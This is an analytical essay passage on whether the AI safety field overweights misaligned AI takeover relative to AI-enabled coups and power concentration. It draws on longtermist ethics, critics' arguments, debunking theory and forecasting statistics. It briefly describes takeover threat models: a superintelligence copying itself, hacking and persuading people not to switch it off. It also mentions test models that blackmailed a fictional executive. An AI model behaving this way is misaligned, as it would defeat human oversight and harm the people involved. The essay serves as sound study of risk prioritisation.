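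The same beliefs make temporary disasters seem minor. Bostrom called the great catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone uses AI to create a pandemic that kills a billion people, and a 2% chance that misaligned AI kills all eight billion. If only people alive today count, the pandemic is slightly worse, with 200 million expected deaths against 160 million. Cremer and Kemp cite a cautious estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future even if humanity never left Earth. If those people count equally and the pandemic doesn't prevent any of them from existing, takeover is about a million times worse than the pandemic.

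Moral assumptions can therefore explain why longtermists rank takeover so far above misuse that humanity could recover from, but they do much less to explain why takeover ranked above power concentration. If a permanent dictatorship also had a 2% chance of happening and would halve the value of the future, a longtermist would consider it half as bad as the takeover and still vastly worse than the pandemic. Several of the people who did most to draw attention to AI-enabled coups are longtermists, as one would expect if longtermist values alone give no reason to put either danger first.

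People can also worry about takeover without valuing the far future this way. In 2023 Christiano gave about an 11% chance that most people would die in an AI takeover. Even if "most" means only half, this is more than 400 million expected deaths among people already alive. Cremer and Kemp themselves say there is a strong case for concern about extinction under many moral theories, though they dispute that all these theories also support longtermism. One philosopher they cite thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, and gives no weight to people who would never be born.

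The critics are right that very large future populations can make small probabilities decisive. Gebru remembers someone telling her, more than ten years before the Truthdig event, that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence made it the most important problem in the world. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that multiplying small probabilities by huge populations lets any existential risk outweigh human rights violations today. This is a good objection to someone who works on takeover because of a one-in-a-million chance, but it has less force against someone who thinks the chance is 10%.

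The paper also suggests a reason why takeover might have received more attention than power concentration. Loi and colleagues argue that longtermists concentrate on outcomes nearly everyone agrees are bad, which makes the work look politically neutral and lets them avoid questions about democracy and justice. Almost nobody favours extinction, but anyone working on power concentration has to say which government or company has too much power, and will make enemies. Karnofsky's reservations about deciding whose leadership is good fit this explanation. If it is correct, the field could have emphasised takeover partly because it was easier to agree that takeover would be bad, whatever its probability.

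### Who decides what safety means

In *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson asked on whose terms AI safety would be defined. Their question remains even if every estimate of takeover risk is correct, because someone still has to decide how much is acceptable and what people should give up to reduce it.

Cremer and Kemp give the most detail about who has been deciding. Most of the main research centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and technology billionaires had funded much of the work. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, a broader group that includes total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp say that none of this makes the field's beliefs wrong, but they object that it is risky for a small minority with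 unusual values to have so much influence over everyone's future.

Loi and colleagues also trace that influence in government. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The community therefore had access to an important lawmaker, but showing that it narrowed the Senate's priorities would require comparing the adviser's recommendations with what Heinrich would otherwise have done.

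A defender of the field could answer that every moral outlook is overrepresented somewhere. Longtermists dominate a few institutes but are absent from most of the world's ministries, charities and universities, so their concentration on extinction may be a reasonable division of labour. This defence is less convincing when governments that need advice about advanced AI have few other sources for it.

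The group's narrowness is a reason to doubt its probability estimates only if its members share a mistake, and the earlier evidence on whether they do is mixed. Researchers educated in Asia were, if anything, more worried about AI than those educated near the field's main centres, but MIT's international panel did not put misalignment among its top five concerns. The panel's answer gives some support to the critics' charge about how the field ranks risks.

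In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that stops a company from openly releasing its AI model must explain why, unlike someone who picks the winner of a horse race. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. One reader replied that uncertainty works in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is also an uncertain forecast.

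Some people have tried to broaden the field. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a meeting that Lazar helped organise in November 2023 between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, notes in its account that most AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a good deal about how AI affects people. A *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in what the two camps want from AI, despite past conflict over priorities. Wider participation would make decisions about takeover more legitimate, and might also bring in scholars of coups and authoritarian rule, whom the field has lacked.

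### Who profits from the fear

The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who published *The AI Con* in 2025, told KQED that AI's boosters and doomers are two sides of the same coin. According to netwars' 2025 review of the book, they think both groups ignore the harm AI is already doing. Boosters promise a benevolent superintelligence, while doomers frighten people with "fake scenarios" such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Bender and Hanna think both groups make AI sound more powerful than it is, which helps the companies selling it. In a passage quoted by Eye, they say that people who cared about humanity's future would be trying to cut carbon emissions, but they see a rush to build larger models that use more energy.

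This would be a strong argument about probability if AI were never going to become much more capable, since takeover and AI-enabled coups both require very capable systems. In that case, more of the remaining danger would come from what people can do with existing AI. But the book went to press in late 2024, and AI has become far more capable since, so it is now much harder to argue that powerful AI is only a sales pitch, though companies do use it as one.

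Loi and colleagues argue that a company risks little financially by warning about superintelligence, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI kills everyone. They add that the warning makes the company look responsible and may reduce pressure on it over discrimination or manipulation. Torres told AFP that some people sincerely believe in the danger, but that profit motivates much of the talk about extinction.

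Companies can also have an interest in playing down the risk, however. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. They cite whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, publicly dismissed much of the concern as speculative. Because a commercial motive can explain either a warning or a denial, it is poor evidence about whether either is true.

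Stephen Casper, who works in AI safety, makes a more specific version of the charge in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*. He notes that the leading companies acknowledge catastrophic risk but mostly describe it as a technical problem of alignment. If they solve that problem, they could gain trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. Describing the danger as a company with too much power would be much less convenient for them, because the remedy would be to restrain the company.

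Casper's argument could explain why misaligned takeover got more attention than power concentration, since AI companies pay many alignment researchers. Researchers could test this by comparing how company employees and equally skilled people at independent organisations rank the dangers. If employees consistently ranked coups by company leaders lower, self-interest would be a plausible reason, although people worried about such coups may also refuse to work at those companies. This financial incentive can't explain how the emphasis began, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about takeover before any of today's leading AI companies had products to protect.

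### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Loi and colleagues also accuse the field of *technological determinism*, meaning that it treats superintelligence as inevitable when people could choose not to build it. Carlsmith avoided this by treating it as uncertain whether people could build the relevant systems and would have strong incentives to use them. Treating both as certain would raise his estimate of catastrophe from 5% to about 10%. But the risk of a coup that needed the same systems would also roughly double, so misaligned takeover's share of the risk would stay the same.

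Cremer and Kemp also noted that *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommended alignment research and did not propose delaying or stopping AI. They thought people in the field were more willing to halt dangerous biological research, possibly because AI, unlike engineered viruses, is central to the future they hope for. This explanation fitted the evidence in 2021 but fits less well now. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. The same month, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause wasn't enough and that the world should shut development down.

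AlgorithmWatch's other complaint is false precision. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Loi and colleagues object that experts' probabilities are only personal judgements, and they add that putting them into formulas hides how little anyone knows. They suspect that forecasters favour dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. In a longer chain, violations of human rights could weaken democracy, which could prevent countries from cooperating and leave humanity unable to deal with a grave threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they admit that showing forecasters neglect it would take empirical research.

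Narayanan and Kapoor point out that uncertainty itself could raise published estimates. Under the scoring rule used in some forecasting competitions, a forecaster who can't settle on a single probability does best to report the average of her guesses. Suppose she thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally good guesses for takeover. She would report 3.7%, although her middle guess is 1%. For an AI-enabled coup, she can draw on past coups, so her guesses might be 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which average about 1.2%. Takeover would then make up three quarters of the two risks combined, even though her middle guess for each is 1%.

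The average is the right number for her to use if she considers the three guesses equally good. But most of takeover's lead comes from her being less sure about it. If better evidence ruled out the 10% guess, takeover would fall to about 0.6% and rank below the coup. If it ruled out the 0.1% guess instead, takeover would rise to 5.5%. Anyone defending a high share for takeover should therefore be able to say how much of it depends on the top of the range.

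Narayanan and Kapoor also think a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment within the safety community. If so, people should give higher estimates in public than they do anonymously, which would be easy to check.

### Whether doom stories distract from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI doomsday distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, examined this "distraction argument". They broke it into claims that talking about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, encourages companies to talk about future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

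Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and other current problems while vetoing a bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that priorities may sometimes conflict, for example over whether to spend effort removing bias from training data.

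The paper may have dismissed the claim about investment too quickly. According to the AFP report, Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting OpenAI funded, and Gebru says effective altruists gave Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. People worried about superintelligence therefore helped finance at least two of the companies now trying to build it. This is better evidence than the paper allows, though it doesn't show that they caused the boom after ChatGPT.

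Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about existential risk distract people from current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who saw such stories became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers.

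Institutions differ from individuals because legislatures have limited time and funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. That argument and the experiment's result could both be true if citizens keep caring about biased algorithms while officials spend their time on superintelligence. The experiment also compared future catastrophes with present harms, which is not the comparison at issue within the safety community. A version for that debate would show people a story about misaligned AI and then ask how worried they were about a dictator with obedient AI.

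### Human failings and chances to intervene

Swoboda and colleagues also reconstructed an argument from *human frailty*. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, greedy or malicious, and there are already good reasons to guard against such people, so there is little need for separate work on superintelligence or AI takeover.

One objection is that we may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. If every possible mistake counts as human frailty, the argument's starting point is true but gives no guidance. A weaker version of the argument holds up better. A company that ignores warnings and hides its plans from regulators makes both a misaligned takeover and a coup more likely, so making it answer to outsiders would reduce both risks. That is a reason to put more of the field's effort into governance, whichever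 danger is greater.

The third argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. They can decide not to build a superintelligence, and Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". If one is built, they can decide not to let it control its own power supply, not to automate the whole economy and not to give it weapons. They could also switch it off.

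Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any of this would work once a superintelligence existed. They think it could copy itself, use hacking to get whatever people withheld from it, and persuade them to leave it running. They have more hope for decisions made before then, but point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause.

Their reply assumes that the AI is already far more capable than the people trying to stop it. That is true of superintelligence by definition, but a critic who expects gradual progress will ask about the years before it arrives. People could still switch systems off then, and Carlsmith thought they would probably prevent a takeover even after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. The strength of their reply therefore depends on how quickly AI moves from systems people can stop to systems they can't, and on whether companies would give up a profitable model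 in time.

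## Whether an origin story can discredit an estimate

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. If someone read *Superintelligence* at nineteen, joined a field full of people who had done the same and now earns her living there, that history can make her fear of misaligned takeover look suspect, but it doesn't show that she is wrong.

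In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the philosopher Guy Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone who wants to reject those views has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave for them. Kahane complains that some scholars make a surprising guess about what caused a view, treat the guess as established, and then treat the view as discredited.

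Origins matter more when someone offers a conclusion without the reasons. A forecaster who says "25%" usually can't show how she got from the evidence to that number, so her listeners have to decide whether to trust her judgement. Sometimes a belief's cause is also its justification. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. If he learned that he had confused Tom's baby with someone else's, that fact about the belief's origin would be a good reason to drop it.

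### Wrong beliefs and unreliable sources

Suppose a woman's bathroom scale reads 70 kilograms. If a more accurate scale reads 60, she has evidence that 70 is wrong. But if she discovers that her scale is stuck at 70, she has learned nothing about her weight. She should go back to whatever she would have guessed without the scale, which might well be 70. Philosophers say that the more accurate reading *rebuts* her belief that she weighs 70, while the discovery that her scale is stuck *undercuts* it.

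An origin story can at most undercut the belief that takeover is the main danger. A critic who proves that safety organisations hire people who already fear takeover has a reason to stop relying on those people's estimates, just as one would stop relying on a stuck scale, but has not shown that takeover is unlikely. Evidence that training reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend would rebut the belief.

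### When an influence should worry the believer

The best-known recent debunking argument comes from ethics. In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street pointed out that natural selection has shaped what people value, such as their own children's welfare. If moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks, and selection had nothing to do with them, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring was objectively good, which is a simpler explanation of our values than that our ancestors survived because they recognised moral truths. Street concluded that moral truths are not independent of our attitudes.

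Kahane set out the general form of such arguments. The causal premise identifies what produced a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this cause does not track the truth, which roughly means that it would have produced the same belief even if the facts had been different. If both premises are true, the belief is unjustified. An evolutionary origin does much less to discredit our beliefs about lions, because people who failed to notice lions left fewer descendants.

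Nearly every belief has some cause that is irrelevant to its truth, so such causes can't all discredit the beliefs they produce. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks which ones should worry us. She discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

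Vavova imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video, then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. They find the data convincing. The experimenters then reveal that hidden cues in the video had primed half of them to interpret the data that way, but won't say which half. A participant can't reply, "The data really were convincing, so I wasn't primed," because she would be relying on the judgement in question. The experimenters might conceivably have been primed too, but they needn't worry, because they have no particular reason to think so.

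Vavova thinks people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. She rejects a stricter rule that people must revise their beliefs unless they can independently prove themselves reliable, because it would lead them to doubt almost everything. By her standard, Cohen should worry because he considered Harvard just as good a place to learn philosophy. If he had known that Harvard's students were unusually likely to be swayed by a charismatic professor, he could have kept his view.

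An alignment researcher can apply the same test. Suppose an equally able friend came to AI through human rights work and thinks coups are the greater danger. The researcher can't defend her route into the field by saying it led her to the truth about takeover. She could say it taught her how developers train AI systems, which her friend doesn't understand. The friend could answer that she has studied why soldiers obey illegal orders. If neither has an independent reason to trust her own background more, both should become less confident.

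White suspects that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they reveal disagreement. On this view, Cohen had reason to worry only because intelligent people at Harvard thought he was wrong. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, people would all agree but would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. If she is right, agreement within the safety community offers little reassurance when the same books and employers produced it.

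Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, is more doubtful that origin stories can show beliefs to be unjustified. She uses the term "genealogical anxiety" for the fear that they might. As the "worldmaking" in her title suggests, ideas also change the world, and their history can reveal how. A history of the term "AI safety" might show that it led funders to support computer scientists when they could have supported constitutional lawyers. That would be worth knowing even if all the field's published probabilities were accurate.

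### The argument against takeover-weighted estimates

Applied to AI risk, the debunking argument looks like this:

1. *Causal premise.* Members of the safety community give misaligned takeover the largest share of AI risk because of the field's founding theory, recruitment and funding.
2. *Insensitivity premise.* Those causes would have led them to do so whether or not takeover was the largest risk.
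3. *Conclusion.* The fact that they give takeover the largest share is therefore no evidence that it is the largest risk.

The causal premise is partly true, but it exaggerates what needs explaining, because the field's estimates are fairly moderate. Most of them attribute about half of the risk to misaligned AI. The field's history explains how it divides its money and people better than it explains these estimates.

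The premise also leaves out the possibility that people responded to good reasons. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes this point about ethics by comparing purely causal explanations of moral beliefs with purely causal explanations of competent mathematical beliefs. A historian could trace a mathematician's belief in a theorem to her school, her supervisor and her research grant without mentioning that she had followed the proof. Some people who fear takeover, including Yudkowsky and Bengio, have similarly followed an argument or changed their minds.

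Something can lead people to study a question without biasing what they find. Suppose a doctor always examines her patients' lungs with special care because her father died of lung disease. When she finds a shadow on an X-ray, her father's death is no reason to doubt it. Similarly, if *Superintelligence* led people to study misaligned AI, that doesn't discredit what they found.

But the doctor hasn't looked at the heart, so she may still be wrong about which disease is most likely to kill her patient, even though her careful examination makes her more reliable about the lungs. Unequal attention is therefore a much bigger problem for estimates of takeover's *share* of the risk than for estimates of its probability. This is the strongest part of the debunking argument, because far fewer people have studied how someone could use AI to seize power than have studied misaligned takeover.

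According to the insensitivity premise, the safety community would still put takeover first even if it were only a minor danger, perhaps because AI systems reliably adopted the goals people gave them. There are some signs that it might. Adamczewski documented that much of the concern survived when people stopped expecting a sudden jump in AI ability, and at least one large training programme has screened applicants partly by how they rank the risks.

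Still, many people in the field would surely have noticed something in that world, where models would presumably not have blackmailed a fictional executive or attacked a stranger's software project. Most of the 2020 respondents had already lowered their estimates for the "Superintelligence" scenario, so their views could change in the reassuring direction. The community's estimates of the *level* of risk very likely depend at least partly on the facts. Its views on how takeover compares with coups could depend on them much less, because few of the observations that would change those views come up in an alignment researcher's work.

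### How much the community's word is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much partial insensitivity should reduce trust. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 40% chance that takeover is the largest share of AI risk, then learns that the safety community says it is. How much this should change her mind depends on how much more likely the community would be to say so if it were true than if it were false.

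Her starting probability of 40% can be represented as 100 equally likely worlds, in 40 of which takeover is the largest share. If the community would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, it would say so in 36 of those 40 worlds and 36 of the other 60. The claim would be true in half the worlds where she hears it, so hearing it should raise her probability to 50%. If the community would say so 90% of the time either way, it would still say so in 36 of the 40 worlds, but also in 54 of the other 60. The claim would then be true in 36 of the 90 worlds where she hears it, so her probability should stay at 40%.

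| Chance the community says so if true | Chance it says so if false | Her probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% |

Even the worst origin story in the table only returns her estimate to 40%. The community's opinion could push it lower only if members were more likely to put takeover first when it wasn't the largest risk than when it was. A critic who hears that the field is biased and concludes that takeover probably isn't the main danger must be basing that conclusion on something other than the bias.

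A known bias can also make statements that go against it more informative. If the middle row is right and the community says that takeover is *not* the largest share, her probability should fall to 14%. Christiano's estimate is interesting for this reason. He built his career on alignment but attributed about half of the risk to causes other than takeover, which is more surprising than the same estimate would be from a scholar of dictatorships.

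All of this discounts testimony, but published arguments are separate evidence. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's six premises and replace his probabilities with their own, and his past work for a large funder of AI safety doesn't affect this exercise. If the newcomer ignored what the community said but judged that arguments as good as its own were twice as likely if takeover is the largest share as if it isn't, she could go from 40% to about 57%.

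Sempere's argument implies that she should also allow for how much more effort people have put into arguments about takeover than into arguments about coups. This is a reason to count the published arguments as perhaps one and a half times as good as expected, rather than twice as good, which would take her to 50%.

### Worry about risks that are hard to analyse

Another debunking explanation doesn't depend on ideology, recruitment or funding. One member of the existential-risk community suggested that people worry most about risks that are hard to analyse, because nobody can rule them out. Unlike climate scientists, people who study misaligned AI have had to rely largely on analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may differ greatly from future ones.

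Suppose people hear about 20 possible threats to humanity and reasonably give each a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Ten are easy to study, and research lowers the estimate for each of nine to 1% and raises the estimate for the tenth to 91%. The other ten stay at 10% because nobody can learn much about them. Eleven threats now have estimates above 5%, and ten of those are there because they are hard to study.

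Nobody in this example has made a mistake. Someone who looks at one of the hard threats can expect a 90% chance that understanding it better would make her worry less, and a 10% chance that it would make her worry far more. The average of the two outcomes is still 10%. It can therefore be rational to work on a danger even though the work will probably prove unnecessary.

This puts a lot of weight on the 10% that everyone started from. Some people start closer to 50% and ask for evidence that AI *won't* kill everyone, while others start very low and wait to be argued upwards. If research can't move either group far, their final estimates will mostly reflect where they started. An origin story therefore does more damage here than it would to a belief with plenty of evidence behind it.

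The origin story helps explain why people worry more about AI than about asteroids. It does less to explain why they worry more about misaligned takeover than about coups, because a coup by a ruler whose soldiers are machines is also hard to analyse and so should also have stayed on the list.

### The optimiser's curse

In June 2026 the blogger titotal offered a mathematical version of this suspicion in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, based on a well-known statistical effect called the *optimiser's curse*. When someone ranks many options by uncertain estimates, the top option is probably there partly because they overestimated it. Auction bidders face the same problem. The winner tends to be whoever overvalued the item most, so careful bidders offer less than they think it is worth.

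The model simulates a researcher who compares 100 threats to humanity:

1. Each threat gets a true probability of causing extinction, drawn from a power law. The minimum is one in ten million, and each tenfold increase in probability leaves a tenth as many threats above it.
2. The researcher's estimate multiplies the true probability by a random error. About 68% of her estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth in either direction.
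3. She picks the threat with the highest estimate, and the simulation compares that estimate with the true probability.

Over several thousand repetitions, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a median factor of 60,000. Typically, they gave it about a 1% chance of wiping out humanity when the true figure was around one in a million.

A rough calculation explains the 60,000. The largest of 100 random errors is usually about two and a half standard deviations above the middle one. One standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so the largest error should be a factor of about 100 to the power of 2.5, or 100,000. The size of the overestimate therefore depends mostly on how large the errors are and how many threats the researcher considers. With only ten threats, the median overestimate fell to about 1,000.

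Critics in the comments thought the simulation's assumptions had produced its answer. dan.pandori objected that the true risks in it mostly lay within a factor of 100 of one another, while the errors spanned about eight powers of ten. titotal replied with a version that had smaller errors and larger differences between the true risks. The median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

Errors as large as the model assumes are plausible for individuals. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of non-zero answers on AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%. If the answers followed the same kind of bell curve as the model's errors, one standard deviation would be a factor of about 50. Averaging many people's estimates should reduce the error, unless they share the same mistake.

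The assumption about the true risks is harder to accept. Under the power law in the main simulation, there is only about a one-in-10,000 chance that *any* of the 100 threats has a true probability above 10%. The model therefore almost rules out a large risk before anyone looks at the evidence. The famous overestimation factor also can't apply to large risks, because no estimate can exceed 100%, so nobody can overestimate a 10% risk by more than ten times.

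titotal admitted that this was probably the weakest part of the model. Power laws describe the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks fairly well, but those are comparisons within one kind of danger. No data show how the risk of extinction varies between different kinds. He also said that nobody could check the model against reality, and that the true overestimate might be far larger or smaller.

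The simulation usually ranks a different threat first each time, whereas AI stays near the top of real lists of threats. To explain the difference, titotal pointed to the community's history. In 1999, Yudkowsky considered a war fought with nanotechnology the greatest threat and expected it by 2015. He later settled on AI, and in titotal's account an early overestimate then spread through a close-knit community. The community might now be debating how friendly aliens are, titotal suggested, if its founders had been preoccupied with alien invasion.

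Another commenter, Jack_S, called this an extraordinary claim that needed much more evidence. He argued that several people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked or quantified it, and that tests of AI systems had since given them more evidence. That is a good reply to the idea that today's concern only repeats an early guess. Still, researchers who use an old theory to interpret new evidence can repeat the error that led to the theory.

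### What the curse would do to the ranking

Even if everyone's top estimate is too high, the ranking may still hold. A commenter called MaxReith noted that in the basic model, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to choose. The estimates in that model are equally unreliable, so a sensible correction lowers them without changing their order.

The order can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. In another version of the simulation, half of the threats were "grounded", with estimates off by around a factor of ten, and half were "speculative", with estimates off by around a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, when the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one.

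The standard correction pulls each estimate towards what is typical for threats of that kind, and pulls harder on the less reliable ones:

**corrected estimate = typical risk × (raw estimate ÷ typical risk)ᵏ**

Here *k* is *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is how widely the true risks vary and *e* is how large the errors are, both in powers of ten. Suppose the typical AI catastrophe has a probability of 1% and *s* is 0.5, so most true risks are within about a factor of three of 1%.

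| | Misaligned takeover | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 20% | 10% |
| Size of errors (*e*) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *k* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Corrected estimate | 4.5% | 6.3% |

The initial estimate for takeover is twice the one for power concentration, but the corrected estimate is lower. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty would raise the corrected estimates somewhat, to 6.2% for takeover and 7.2% for power concentration, without changing their order. If the errors for power concentration were as large as those for takeover, its corrected estimate would be only 3.2%, and takeover would remain the more likely of the two.

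The optimiser's curse therefore weakens the case for focusing on misaligned takeover only if people can estimate the risk of power concentration more reliably than the risk of takeover. They may be able to do this for familiar kinds of coup, but there is little reason to think they can for a coup by the head of an AI company with a secretly loyal army of robots.

### The same test for everyone else

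Critics of the safety community also have backgrounds that can shape their views. Someone who has spent her career on algorithmic bias might well consider superintelligence a distraction whether or not it was dangerous, and an executive with shares in an AI company has obvious reasons to be reassuring. Their opinions deserve a similar discount, and so does any attempt to dismiss them by tracing their views to a rival ideology. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and how they came to make that argument doesn't affect whether it is sound.

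Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where dramatic change usually doesn't happen. The habit of expecting little change serves them well on most questions, but it could lead them to give a low probability of extinction even if the true risk were high. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the risk is above 5%. If superforecasters would give a low figure 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% when it is high, hearing their low figure should lower that 40% only to 36%.

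Questions that will be answered soon are a better test of forecasters. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely the world's ten largest economies were to slide towards authoritarian rule. In a few years we can compare those forecasts with what happened. Such a slide is much milder than permanent, unchecked power, but accurate forecasts of it would lend some support to the panel's views on power concentration. Forecasts of misaligned takeover are harder to test this way, because no milder version of it is as easy to score.

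Estimates of power concentration also have an origin story. A few colleagues at Forethought did much of the early work, and American politics made the danger vivid. The February 2026 summit resembles Vavova's experiment quite closely, since some attendees read the memos on human takeover before answering the survey. The memos give those attendees, but not the ones who answered first, a specific reason to wonder whether they were swayed.

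### What a believer should do

If everyone completely discounted everyone else's testimony, they would all return to their initial estimates, but those have histories too, so they aren't neutral. Dividing the risk equally among the causes wouldn't help either, because the result would depend on how someone grouped them.

Vavova's rule avoids this problem because it requires people to set aside only the belief in question and the arguments for it. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rested on the disputed distinction. He would have nothing left to judge his own reliability by, and her rule would not require him to revise. People who study AI are in a better position because what they know about how models behave in tests, or how past coups succeeded, doesn't depend on which danger they think is larger.

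Suppose an alignment researcher is 70% confident that takeover makes up the largest share of AI risk. She then decides there is an even chance that her education in the field has left her unable to judge this. She should fall back to the newcomer's 40% if it has and keep her 70% if it hasn't, so her overall probability should be 55%. She is a good deal less confident than before, but still thinks takeover is more likely than not to be the largest share.

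She could learn more by checking which of her reasons she can defend without mentioning anyone she admires. If she can explain why training might produce a deceptive AI, but can only say that "most people in the field" consider coups less likely, her estimate of takeover may be sound, but she has examined only one of the two risks and taken the comparison between them from other people. She could spend a month with people who study how armies and officials come to serve a dictator, and ask them what would change if he no longer needed soldiers.
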